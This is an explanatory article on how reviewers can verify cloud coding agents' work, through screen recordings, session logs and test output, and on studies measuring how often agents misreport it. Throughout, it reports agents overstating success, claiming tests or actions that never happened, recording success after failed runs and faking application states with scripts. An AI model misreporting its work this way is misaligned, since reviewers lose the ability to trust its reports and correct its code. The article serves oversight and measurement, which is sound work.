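Each Cursor agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a full desktop. The agent starts the application there, opens it in a browser, and operates it with a mouse and keyboard while a tool records the screen. The agent then attaches the screenshots or video to its work.

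Cognition says that Devin's model receives a screenshot, picks out a button or text field, clicks or types, and takes another screenshot to see what happened. The model therefore judges the result from a series of still images, even when the reviewer gets a video. In *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale*, an account of Cognition's work on testing, Pesok (2026) explains that a brief notification can fall between two screenshots, so the model may misjudge whether it appeared.

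In Cursor, the model usually decides whether to record anything. Jonas Nelle, who works on the feature, said in Latent Space's podcast episode *Cursor's Third Era* that Cursor instructs the model to test complex changes but not simple text edits. Users can turn testing off for a task, or set rules for parts of a project in AGENTS.md.

Devin offers to test the application after it opens a pull request. It reads the diff, plans a test of the most important path through the feature, and sends the plan to the user, who can correct it. Cognition says Devin runs the test once CI has passed and Devin has dealt with any review comments. The video of the test is therefore more likely to show the final code than one recorded before the agent pushes, although a later commit would still make it outdated.

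Software then edits Devin's video. It shortens pauses, zooms in on the cursor, and slows down around text labels that the model wrote during the test, such as "Feature confirmed working". These labels are the model's own claims. The editing could make a slow page seem fast or leave a fault outside the frame. The web player lists the model's checks as passed, failed or untested. According to Pesok, Devin "will lie less about its findings" if it states what it expects just before each action, though he gives no figures.

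Google introduced a simpler version for Jules in August 2025. A user who asks Jules to verify a website gets back a screenshot with the code changes (Google, *Jules can test web-apps and show you the results*, 2025). Later that month, Jules began displaying images in the diff, so an agent can commit a screenshot alongside the code. This keeps the two together, but an ordinary image file doesn't identify which version of the code it shows.

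### Two examples from Cursor

In *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Robbins describe several tasks from Cursor's own work. In one small task, they asked an agent to replace a fixed label in the editor, "Read lints", with one that shows the result of linting, an automatic check of code for likely errors. The agent wrote two messages, "No linter errors" for a clean file and "Found N errors" for a file with N errors. It tested one file with several errors and one with none. Nelle and Robbins say the video shows the clean file with the correct label.

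The two files cover both messages, which is sensible for such a small fix, but neither file has exactly one error. If the code puts the number before the word "errors", a file with one error would produce "Found 1 errors". A reviewer could check this by reading a line or two of the diff.

A larger task was to link every component on each plugin's page in the Cursor Marketplace to its source file on GitHub. Cursor told the agent to test this with the Prisma plugin. The agent recorded a video of itself opening that plugin's page and clicking each component to check the link.

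A feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off, controlled access to the marketplace page. The agent bypassed the flag for local testing and undid the bypass before pushing. It also rebased its work, reapplying its changes on top of the newest main branch, then resolved conflicts with other edits and squashed everything into one commit.

These are all normal steps, and pushing the bypass would have been worse. But they mean that the program in the video ran different code from what the agent delivered. The page in the video opened regardless of the flag's setting. The flag controls access again in the delivered code, so the video can't show whether the page opens for the right users.

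If the agent recorded the video before rebasing, the delivered code also contains other people's newer work and the agent's conflict resolutions, none of which was running in the video. A badly resolved conflict could break the links for one kind of component even though the video shows them working.

The bypass would not appear in the final diff or the squashed commit, so a reviewer would have to learn of it from the work report or the session transcript. Yang and colleagues argue that evidence has to match a claim's object, conditions and state. The plugin video shows the right object (the links), but under different conditions and possibly in an earlier state of the code.

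In some applications, the agent can reach the page without editing the code. Cognition describes scripts that set feature flags in the browser's storage before Devin starts a test. Devin then tests the same code an ordinary user would run, with only the feature flags set differently.

### What one successful run establishes

A recording shows that one path through the software worked once, in the build the agent was running. For the date-parsing fix, the agent might record the screen while it imports a booking dated 31/12/2026 and the page then lists it under 31 December. That is good evidence that the page no longer rejects this date.

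The video is much weaker evidence that the page reads day-first dates correctly. The new code might try the month first and switch the order only when that fails. It would read 31/12/2026 correctly because there is no 31st month, but the page would list 05/06/2026 under 6 May instead of 5 June, without any error message. The video would look the same with this code as with a correct fix.

A recording shows only the paths the agent tried. The site might have a second form that uses a different date function, and the agent may never have opened it. The screen also doesn't show everything that happens on the server. The new booking could appear in the list because the browser still has it in memory, even though the server failed to save it. Reloading the page on camera would help rule that out, but it wouldn't reveal a confirmation email sent with the wrong date.

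Agents can record some server behaviour on video through the interface. In one of Nelle's demonstrations on the Latent Space podcast, an agent had improved the error message shown when a password or key exceeds a size limit. It used the browser's developer tools to insert 5,000 characters into the field and pressed Save. The video apparently cut off too early, so Nelle pointed to a screenshot of the new message instead.

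Inserting the text by script saved typing and still tested the Save button. Pesok reports a more problematic shortcut, in which models run JavaScript to create a state directly instead of clicking through the application. The recording then shows that the state exists, but not that a user can reach it. Nelle also showed a video of a new tooltip that the agent seemed to have recorded in a gallery of separate components. Such a video shows what the tooltip looks like, but not whether it works on the real page.

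A single screenshot usually shows less than a video. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes the statement "one pre-interaction screenshot is not verification of behavior" in its instructions for an AI checker. A screenshot of the import page taken before anyone submits a date shows only the layout.

One successful run is enough to prove some claims. Nelle and Robbins describe an agent that investigated a security flaw that could let a web page steal the clipboard's contents. The agent copied a test identifier, opened a page it had built to exploit the flaw, and clicked a button. The page then displayed the identifier, which shows that the attack works. A video of the attack failing after a fix would prove much less, because a slightly different attack might still succeed.

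For ordinary bugs, recordings from before and after the fix are better than a single recording. Cursor's `/repro` command tells the agent to film the bug before fixing it and then film the same steps afterwards. In Nelle's example, images that a user had removed from a request still reached the agent. In the first video, the request had one image left, but the agent received five. In the second, it received only one. The first video shows that these steps trigger the bug, so the bug's absence from the second is evidence of a fix.

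People rarely show the software both before and after a change. Hao and colleagues examined 1,113 images, animations and videos from pull requests by human authors, and found that only 15.9% of the still images and 6.8% of the videos showed the software before the change. They recommend that agents capture the software before and after, which should be easy for an agent that already controls a browser.

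Recordings can also reveal a misunderstanding that tests would miss. Nelle's colleague Samantha said on the podcast that she used to download and run an agent's branch and then find a checkbox where she had asked for a toggle. A short video shows such a mistake immediately. Nelle called video a starting point and "not a substitute for reviewing code".

Cognition sets a more ambitious goal in its documentation, a recording that makes a reviewer think "yep, it works" and merge the pull request. But on the same page, it advises users who need more exhaustive coverage to rely on test suites and CI. That advice is sound for the date-parsing fix, because a test can check 05/06/2026 and hundreds of other dates in less time than it takes to record one import.

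### Taking over the agent's desktop

A developer who doubts a recording can try the software herself. Cursor lets a user take control of the agent's desktop, operate the changed application, and hand control back without downloading the branch. On the podcast, Nelle said there was no substitute for a live preview when he wanted to get a feel for a feature.

The main advantage is that the developer chooses the inputs. She could import 05/06/2026 and discover the swapped day and month in under a minute. She could also open a terminal on the same machine and run two commands:

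```text
git status
git log -1
```

The first lists edits that the agent hasn't committed, such as a leftover bypass. The second shows the latest commit, which she can compare with the one in the pull request. If the commits match and there are no uncommitted edits, she can restart the application and know that she is testing the delivered code.

She is still using a machine that the agent set up, with its settings, test data and logged-in account. A page that works there might fail with real bookings. A takeover also gives her colleagues little evidence unless she writes down what she tried.

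### Public links and missing videos

Cursor can place recordings directly in a GitHub pull request description, but only if the user turns on a setting. GitHub fetches images through an intermediary server that needs public addresses, so Cursor gives each recording a long address that is practically impossible to guess. Anyone who has the address can open the recording without logging in. Cursor points out that GitHub used public addresses for all such attachments until May 2023. Someone is more likely to share the link than to guess it. A shared recording of the import page could expose customers' names, so the agent should use invented bookings.

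Links to images and videos can also stop working. When Hao and colleagues tried to identify the formats of 989,807 images and videos in pull requests up to five years old, they failed for about a third, because of dead links, expired access, server errors and timeouts. A team that wants to keep a recording as evidence is safer saving its own copy.

Recordings sometimes fail to appear. Soon after the launch, users complained in the forum thread *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR* that videos never reached GitHub. Cursor didn't yet support posting them there. In the same thread, a user of the web version listed several other faults, including broken links and agents that reported recording a video but never put it in the summary.

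An agent's claim to have recorded a video may be true even if no video appears. In another thread, *Agent Demos not showing inline*, Cursor's staff found a user's missing video in storage. The agent had recorded it correctly, but the page didn't display it because the software that adds annotations had failed. A reviewer should look for the upload event on the run's dashboard before accusing the agent of inventing a recording.

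In *Getting Video Demos out of Cloud Agents*, Mikil_Foss reported that agents often attached broken video files they had made with Playwright, the browser-control tool. Cursor's staff called this a known class of bug.

A recording is often missing because the agent never made one. In *Cannot Use Agent Demos with Prior Environments*, Cursor's staff explained that the agent reliably produces a demonstration on its first run on a project, when its task is to show that the environment works, but concentrates on the code in later runs. They also said that only recent Claude models could record, although staff in *Cloud agents demo recordings aren't working* recommended GPT Codex as well. A missing video therefore doesn't indicate that the change failed. In *Cursor iOS doesn't create demo videos*, staff suggested adding a line to AGENTS.md that always asks for one.

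### Do recordings improve review?

Cursor told users that its agents record a video "so you can review in seconds". There appears to be no published study of whether agents' recordings make review faster or better.

The closest evidence is a study by Hao and colleagues, who compared 891 merged pull requests that contained images or videos with 1,782 that didn't, matching them by project, type of change and size. All the pull requests had human authors.

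| | With visuals | Without visuals |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to merge | 18.36 hours | 15.22 hours |
| Average number of comments | 5.89 | 4.13 |
| Comments about how the interface looks or behaves | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Pull requests with a fix to the visible result after review | 4.7% | 1.2% |

The difference in time to merge was not statistically significant, so the study does not support the idea that visuals speed up review. The difference in visible fixes is more promising, since it could mean reviewers noticed problems in the images that they would have missed in the code.

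But the matching didn't account for whether a change affected the interface. People mostly attach screenshots to changes that users can see, while a matched change might be to server code, with nothing visible to fix. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that interface changes may attract more attention even without screenshots, and they call for controlled experiments.

For agents, such an experiment could give reviewers the same changes with and without the agent's video. Some of the changes should contain faults that the video doesn't show, like the swapped day and month, because a convincing video might lead reviewers to approve code they would otherwise have checked.

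## How often do agents report things their records do not support?

Published figures for how often AI agents misreport their work range from under 2% to over 75%, mostly because some researchers counted claims while others counted whole reports, pull requests or failed tasks. Yang and colleagues' figure of 37.24% is the closest to a reviewer's situation, because they compared complete work reports from real coding sessions with the records behind them.

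### Comparing 435 reports with their records

The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. The developers had turned on a tool that logs each session, and they published the logs with their code. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could find one. After removing reports that were outside the study's scope or that they couldn't place, they had 435. One author labeled each report by comparing it with the earlier conversation and the agent's commands and output, and another verified the labels.

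They called a claim faithful only if the records supported its scope, its conditions and the version of the code it described. To call a claim unfaithful, they needed either evidence against it or a specific assertion that went beyond the records, so a missing test alone wasn't enough. If the agent in the date-parsing session had edited the parser, run nothing and written "I changed the date parser", the claim would be faithful, but "All tests pass" after running only one folder of tests would be unfaithful. They left a claim unresolved when the necessary evidence was unavailable.

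The annotators also accepted ordinary inferences. One agent wrote that `npm install`, the command that installs a JavaScript project's packages, had created a file listing their exact versions. The agent never checked for the file, but the command had succeeded and normally creates it, so the claim counted as faithful. In another report, an agent said a list had "infinite scroll" when the code it had saved used a "Load more" button. That claim was unfaithful, though few reviewers would call it serious. Such an error counts the same in the headline rate as a false statement that a fix works.

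The annotators found no unfaithful claims in 273 of the 435 reports. Another 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. With a sample this size, chance alone could move the share of reports with at least one, 37.24%, by four or five percentage points in either direction.

The team's published accuracy scores for its automatic detector also imply a rate per claim. Of 2,356 claims that the annotators could settle, from 409 of the reports, 484 (about 21%) were unfaithful. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims contain at most 148 of these, so more than two-thirds came from the 57 reports with three or more. A reviewer who finds one unfaithful claim therefore has good reason to check the rest of that report.

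### What kinds of claim go wrong

Yang and colleagues drew their catalogue of errors from a separate set of cases. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had flagged 1,221 instances of inaccurate self-reporting, and Yang's team kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. That left 395 claims, 339 of which had records good enough to classify. Two authors classified the claims independently, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

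| Category | Claims | Share of the 339 | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent says the work is complete, but an identifiable part is missing (110 claims) |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent misstates what a check or search found (21) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent presents a possible cause as established (25) |
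| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent credits work or results to the wrong thing, such as another page or service (13) |

The shares add up to 103.3% because one claim can belong to several categories. The 339 claims have 350 labels across the four categories. For example, "All 14 items are done" could both misstate the number of items and overstate how many the agent had finished.

In one database repair, an agent did real work but overstated its success. A user had reported errors about missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent re-examined the routine and found that it discarded every block of SQL (database commands) because each block began with a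 comment.

The diff in that session would have shown a real, sensible-looking edit, but the agent had not confirmed that the tables existed afterward. Yang's team put 56 claims, or 16.5%, in this group, where an agent treats an intermediate step as proof that the software works.

In another 71 claims (20.9%), the change failed under a condition that the agent had promised to handle. One agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page's search still requested 100 results each time, so the new default never applied.

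Misreported observations are often simpler than faulty explanations. An agent that had created four to-do files reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory listing showed 10. Faulty explanations can do more damage because they misdirect later repairs. An agent working on an audio program that produced no sound blamed one component without any test that separated it from the others.

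Fabricated actions appear to be a small part of this sample. The closest subtype, reports that misstate whether an action happened, when it happened or what it changed, contains 13 claims (3.8%), and only some of those would be fabrications. The true share could be higher because users can notice a page that is still broken much more easily than a command that never ran.

### Whose sessions these are

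Yang and colleagues report the 37.24% only for their sample, not for all of SWE-chat. SWE-chat covers public repositories whose owners chose to log their sessions, so it excludes private company code and probably overrepresents early adopters. Sessions that developers abandoned may have left no saved log, which would hide some of the worst failures. The total also includes reports with unresolved claims, and the rate would rise if any of those claims were false.

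Tang and colleagues report that Claude models produced 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses they annotated, so the 37.24% figure provides little information about Codex or Copilot in particular.

Most of these sessions were conversations in which a developer at the terminal could answer, object and redirect the work, unlike a cloud agent's unattended runs. Tang and colleagues cite SWE-chat's finding that users push back in 41% of turns.

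The catalogue of errors also leaves out mistakes that no user challenged, and the category shares could be quite different if they were included. This doesn't affect the 37.24% figure, because the annotators examined the sampled reports whether or not a user had complained.

### Is misreporting becoming more common?

Tang and colleagues studied a larger set of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat. The rest came from chat histories that developers had exported from code editors and terminal programs and saved in public repositories. The two studies aren't fully independent evidence, because they share data and Yang's catalogue starts from Tang's annotations.

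Tang's team looked for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. They used GPT-5.4 to find candidates and then to discard those that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118 episodes. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then assigned each episode one or more types.

Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. In one, a developer asked an agent to confirm item by item that a feature was complete. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, and the developer responded with an error message about a missing database column.

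The 22.58% is a share of the problems developers raised, so it can't be used as a rate per session. It amounts to roughly 3,640 episodes, which would affect fewer than 18% of sessions even if each occurred in a different one. This is well below 37.24%, which is unsurprising because an episode enters the data only if the developer notices the error and says so in the chat.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of all problems, while the total number of problems per user message fell. The larger share therefore doesn't show that agents misreported their work more often.

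The growth is statistically significant across all sessions combined, but not within editor sessions or terminal sessions alone. Self-reporting errors make up a larger share of the problems in terminal sessions (26.66%) than in editor sessions (20.36%), and terminal sessions became more common late in the period, so some of the growth may reflect that shift.

### Pull request descriptions that don't match the code

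Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with diffs in 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents, all in open-source projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. They gave each description a score:

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

Here $s_s$ measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, $s_f$ whether the kinds of file it mentions actually changed, and $s_t$ whether its wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. All the scores run from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a pull request as a mismatch if $s$ was below 0.61. A description that mentions new tests when no test file changed would lose points on $s_f$. A pull request with an $s_f$ of zero would count as a mismatch, because its $s$ could not exceed 0.60.

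By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a mismatch.

| Agent | Pull requests | Mismatches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% |

Codex wrote 72% of the pull requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects Codex. The Claude Code rate is based on two cases, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

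The score uses no session logs or test output, so it can't show whether 212 tests passed. A description that claims fixes to two date forms when the diff changes only one could still score well, because the file types match. When Gong and colleagues checked the score against 600 pull requests they had labelled by hand, it caught 54.8% of the real mismatches, and 74.2% of the cases it flagged were real mismatches. Adjusting for missed mismatches and false flags raises the overall rate from 1.7% to about 2.4%. The correction is rough because the 600 were spread across agents, tasks and score ranges instead of drawn purely at random.

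The researchers classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong by type of mismatch. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or unfinished text. These percentages are shares of the 432, not of all pull requests.

Claims of changes that weren't there made up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches. Some of these may be pull requests that Copilot opened and never finished. Gong's team advises reviewers to look for an empty diff and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". An unfinished pull request like this wastes a reviewer's time but is unlikely to fool anyone. People merged only 8 of Copilot's 234 mismatched pull requests.

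Across all five agents, people merged 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But they didn't account for code quality, and an agent that fails at a task may produce both bad code and a bad description. The figures therefore don't establish that reviewers rejected the changes because of the descriptions.

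### How often do agents claim success after failing?

In a controlled test, researchers can check the agent's final message against a result they know in advance. When they study real sessions, they often can't tell whether the task succeeded.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests such as flight changes and refunds. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of those failures (35.6%), the agent's final message included a claim about an action that hadn't happened, such as a refund that wasn't in the database. In 753, the agent either acknowledged that it hadn't completed the task or handed it over. The other 361 were ambiguous.

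The same analysis covers AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated email, payment and shopping apps. At the end, the agent records either "success" or "fail". Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. This figure is a poor guide to current coding products. The models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, were old by 2026 standards, and the figure excludes agents that stopped without recording a result, as well as two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished.

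Both rates are shares of failures. A reviewer who reads "done" would rather know what share of success reports are false, and that depends heavily on how often the agent fails. Let $f$ be the share of tasks that fail and $m$ the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. If the agent also reports every real success, the share of false success reports is

$$\frac{fm}{fm + (1-f)}$$

In tau2-bench, $f$ is 0.175 and $m$ is 0.356, so about 7% of success reports are false. If the same agents failed half of their tasks and misreported failures at the same rate, about 26% of their success reports would be false. An agent's success reports therefore become less reliable when a developer gives it harder tasks, even if the agent hasn't changed.

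Agents may also report fewer false successes when someone else can check the result. In tau2-bench, Advani classed 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks as false successes. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecom tasks differ in other ways, and Advani calls for more tests before attributing the lower share to the customer's checks.

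*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) has the closest equivalent for coding work. Four coding agents extended small web applications in three steps each, and Dhuri ran hidden tests on the results. An over-claim meant that an agent said a step was complete but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Over 504 steps, the agents claimed completion 209 times, and 11 (5.3%) of these were over-claims.

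All 11 came from Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, in repositories that contained a 278-word file of coding rules. One rule required certain requests to carry a unique key, so that sending a request twice would have no extra effect. Codex CLI applied the rule to parts of the application that the task hadn't mentioned. The hidden tests didn't send a key, so they failed. Codex CLI's own tests passed, and in each affected repository it stated in its first message that the new function required the key.

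These cases show a disagreement about what the task required, and no agent invented a test result. They come from only four repositories, because the mistake in the first step carried over to the second and third. Dhuri scored all the messages without a second person to check his judgements. The counts also depend on how often an agent says it has finished. Codex CLI claimed completion in 74 of 108 steps and Claude Code in only 18 of 180, so Claude Code had far fewer opportunities to over-claim.

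*AgentSWE*, the benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, involves much harder tasks. It compared the builders' final reports with their records and found that the records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on building an agent from scratch and 3 of 19 on improving an existing agent, or about 15% overall. None of the reports that admitted partial failure contained such a contradiction.

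15% is surprisingly low, given that the programs the builders wrote from scratch scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on hidden cases. But the researchers judged the reports against each builder's records, and the builders never saw the hidden cases. A builder could accurately report that its program passed the two visible examples even if the program failed almost all the other cases, so checking the report can't replace testing the code.

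In a third group of tasks in *AgentSWE*, builders added features to existing agents. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered something, the modified agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted.

### Do agents claim tests that they never ran?

On small tasks, agents in current coding products seem to rarely report things their records do not support. Dhuri could read every command that Claude Code and Codex CLI ran, and in all 288 of their steps the agent had run the tests before writing its final message.

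Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested 14 combinations of model and harness, running each unattended through six small scenarios three times. Parikh compared each run's final message with its command log and counted the runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and said almost nothing about the edits. Gemini CLI did at least one of these in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations had no such runs.

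The first of the three is a fabricated action. The other two are omissions, and Parikh's paper gives no separate count for each. Eighteen runs is also a small sample. An agent that misreports 15% of its runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of reporting all 18 accurately.

### Why the rates differ

The table sets the rates side by side with what each one measures.

| Source | The rate is a share of | What counts as a misreport | Rate |
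|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports | At least one claim that the records contradict or don't support | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Problems that developers raised | The agent misstated the status of its work | 22.58% |
| Gong and colleagues | Pull requests | The description fits the diff poorly | 1.7% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | Failed tasks | The agent claimed an action that hadn't happened | 35.6% |
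| Advani, AppWorld | Failed tasks with a recorded result | The agent recorded success | 75.8% |
| Dhuri | Claims of completion | Fewer than half of the hidden tests passed | 5.3% |
| *AgentSWE* | Final reports | The builder's records contradicted a claim of completion | 15% |
| Parikh | Runs, for each combination | Any of three reporting faults | 0% to 28% |

The rate depends heavily on whether reports or claims are counted. In Yang's annotations, 37% of reports are unsupported but only 21% of claims are, because a report contains several claims and counts as unsupported if any one of them is. Longer reports give an agent more chances to make an unsupported claim, so two agents with the same error rate per claim could have very different rates per report.

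How each paper defines an unsupported claim matters at least as much. Yang's annotators read every claim against the log, so they would count a wrong number of to-do files as an error. Dhuri's measure doesn't cover such details and can flag a report only when most of the hidden tests fail. Gong's score can miss any false statement that doesn't affect the length, file types or general wording of a description.

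The remaining differences come from the tasks and models. Dhuri's applications had around a hundred lines of code in their main file, so an agent could inspect nearly everything before reporting. On identical tasks in tau2-bench, the share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% to 79% across models.

### Do these rates apply to cloud agents?

None of the figures in the table isolates cloud sessions. Gong's rates for Copilot and Devin probably come closest, since both products run in the cloud. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code can run in the cloud or on a developer's computer, and Gong and colleagues don't separate the two. Copilot's rate is about twenty times Devin's, so a single rate for cloud agents would be of little use to someone reviewing the work of one of them.

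The 37.24% figure could be too low or too high for cloud work. During a conversation, a user may catch an error before the agent writes its next report, but a cloud agent gets no such correction. A cloud agent may also have more work to summarize, so more claims to get wrong. But developers may choose smaller and better-defined tasks for an agent they don't plan to supervise. Until someone labels a sample of cloud sessions in the same way, the figure justifies checking reports routinely, but it shouldn't be assumed to hold for any particular product.

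A team can estimate its own rate by randomly sampling 50 recent work reports and comparing each claim with the session log, using Yang's labelling rule. If the true rate were 37%, the estimate would usually be within about 13 percentage points. That is imprecise, but enough to tell an agent with unfaithful claims in a third of its reports from one with hardly any.

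## Can a reviewer confirm that the tests passed?

A reviewer can usually confirm from the session log that an agent ran some tests and that those tests passed. Confirming that every test in the project passes on the delivered code takes more work, because "all tests pass" combines several claims and no single record covers them all.

Suppose the agent in the date-parsing session reports "Fixed; all 212 tests pass", and the log contains these entries:

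```text
14:07  $ pytest -q
       ........................................................................ [ 31%]
       ........................................ssssssssssssssssss.............. [ 62%]
       ........................................................................ [ 93%]
       ..............                                                           [100%]
       212 passed, 18 skipped in 9.84s
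       (exit code 0)
14:11  edits imports/dates.py
14:12  commits "Tidy the date-parsing code" and pushes
```

Each "s" marks a test that pytest skipped. The commit at 14:12 is the last one in the pull request. The table breaks the agent's claim into six questions.

| Question | Record that answers it | Answer in this session |
|---|---|---|
| Did a test command run? | The command in the session log | Yes |
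| Did it finish successfully? | The exit code and the closing line of output | Yes |
| Is the output complete? | The full command, including any filter | Yes |
| Which tests ran? | The test program's counts, compared with a list of the project's tests | 212 of 230 |
| Did they run on the delivered commit? | The order of edits and test runs in the log, compared with the commit history | No |
| Do they exercise the changed behaviour? | The code of the tests | For one date only |

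The agent's number is correct, and a reviewer who searches the log for "212 passed" will find it. But 18 tests never ran, and the agent edited the date parser after the test run.

### Did the test run finish, and is its output complete?

The command in the log must actually run tests. `pytest --collect-only`, for example, lists a project's tests without running them. If the agent ran a script it wrote, the reviewer should open the script, because a line such as `echo "212 passed"` would print a convincing result. *Assay* (2026) describes a research tool that attaches evidence to claims about code, and reports a trial of this trick. The tool rejected a fake test command as implausible. When a real test command ran on the same broken code, the tool rejected the result because of the exit code.

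To confirm that the tests passed, a reviewer needs both an exit code of zero and pytest's closing summary line. Pytest returns 1 if any test fails and 5 if it finds no tests to run. If the harness stops a slow run at its time limit, the log may contain rows of dots with no closing line, which shows only that no test had failed up to that point. The exit code can also mislead, since `pytest -q || true` returns zero even when tests fail.

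A reviewer can judge filtered output by asking whether it would look different if the check had failed. The command `pytest -q | tail -1` keeps only the last line, which normally gives the number of failures, so little is lost. An agent reported filtered output from the code checker Biome as "All clean", but Yang and colleagues note that Biome can print the same summary line alongside errors, so that line can't confirm that the check passed.

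The agent's report also correctly said that the build and the check of the translated text had succeeded. A reviewer who looked up either one in the log would have found good evidence for it, and might then have trusted "All clean" without looking further.

### Which tests ran, and on which version of the code?

A test can be written to skip itself when something it needs, such as a database, is missing. Skipped tests don't change the exit code. They are a particular risk with cloud agents, whose machines may lack internet access, passwords or services that the project's own CI has.

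In the date-parsing session, the reviewer can run `pytest -rs`, which prints the reason for each skip. Suppose the 18 skipped tests all need a database and are the ones that open the import page, submit a booking and check what the site saved. Then the project's most relevant tests for this bug did not run.

An agent can also leave tests out by running only one folder or by selecting tests by name. Pytest reports how many tests it deselected by name, but it doesn't list folders it never opened. The reviewer can get the full list with `pytest --collect-only -q` and compare it with the list from the main branch. If the main branch has 229 tests and the agent added one, the total should be 230. A lower number means the agent's branch is missing at least one test.

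The test result doesn't apply to the delivered commit, because the last edit came four minutes after the tests. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 coding-agent sessions from April to October 2026, divided into episodes that each begin with a message from a person. An estimated 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any independent verification after the last edit. The agents also kept their own to-do lists, and 57.8% of the items they ticked off after an edit had no proof between the edit and the tick.

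The first estimate has a wide margin, from 17.1% to 35.7%, and the sample is small. Khan and K S also have a stake in the result because they propose a system to fix the problem. But even the low end would mean that about one editing episode in six ends with untested changes.

Sometimes the agent works on a version that never reaches the main code. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent pushed a fix to a branch and told the user it was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. Tests on that branch would not have shown whether the merged code worked.

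Tests also run on the files in the agent's folder, whether or not the agent has committed them. If the agent created a file of date formats and forgot to commit it, the tests could pass on its machine and fail everywhere else. Running the tests on a fresh copy of the pull request's latest commit avoids this problem.

### Do the tests exercise the changed behaviour?

A log can't answer this question, so the reviewer has to read the tests. Suppose the agent's new test is:

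```python
def test_day_first():
    assert parse_date("31/12/2026") == date(2026, 12, 31)
```

An assertion, the line that begins with `assert`, makes the test fail if the comparison is false. This test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it detects the bug the developer reported. But it also passes on the faulty fix that swaps the day and month in 05/06/2026. A second assertion for that date would expose the error.

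Yang and colleagues found the same kind of gap in a database migration, a change to how a program stores its data. The agent had to make sure that certain tables had the same indexes, which speed up searches, whether the program had just created, rebuilt or recovered the table. Two tests that compared indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But when a table already had a composite key, an identifier made of several columns, the code returned before adding any missing indexes. Neither test covered a table that had a composite key but lacked the indexes.

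The reviewer could not have found this in the test output. They would have had to read the new code, notice the early return, and ask which test covered it.

A coverage tool can help by recording which lines run during the tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Dipongkor and colleagues that measured what share of the added lines the tests ran in 4,882 pull requests by agents. Existing tests ran 61.5% of them in Java projects but only 27.0% in Python projects. Where the agent changed both code and tests, its tests raised the share in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. In a Python project, all existing tests may therefore pass without running most of the new code.

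High coverage doesn't prove that the code behaves correctly either. The test with 31/12/2026 could run every line of the faulty date function, including the line that swaps the numbers, and still miss the error with 05/06/2026. Coverage is more useful for finding code that no test runs than for showing that the tests check the right thing.

Old tests can cause a similar problem when the intended behaviour changes. Milanese and colleagues describe a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which Claude Code, Codex CLI and another agent, OpenCode, had to update existing tests. The agents repaired failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed but didn't check the updated behaviour. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' reliance on test failures to prompt them to act.

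### Tests that replace the real software with mocks

Programmers use mocks, which are stand-ins for components such as a database or a web service, to make tests fast and repeatable. But a test with a mock is only as good as the match between the mock and the component it replaces. For example, a test of the import page might replace the date function with a mock that always returns 31 December 2026. That test could show that the page displays a date, but it would pass even if the real date function were broken.

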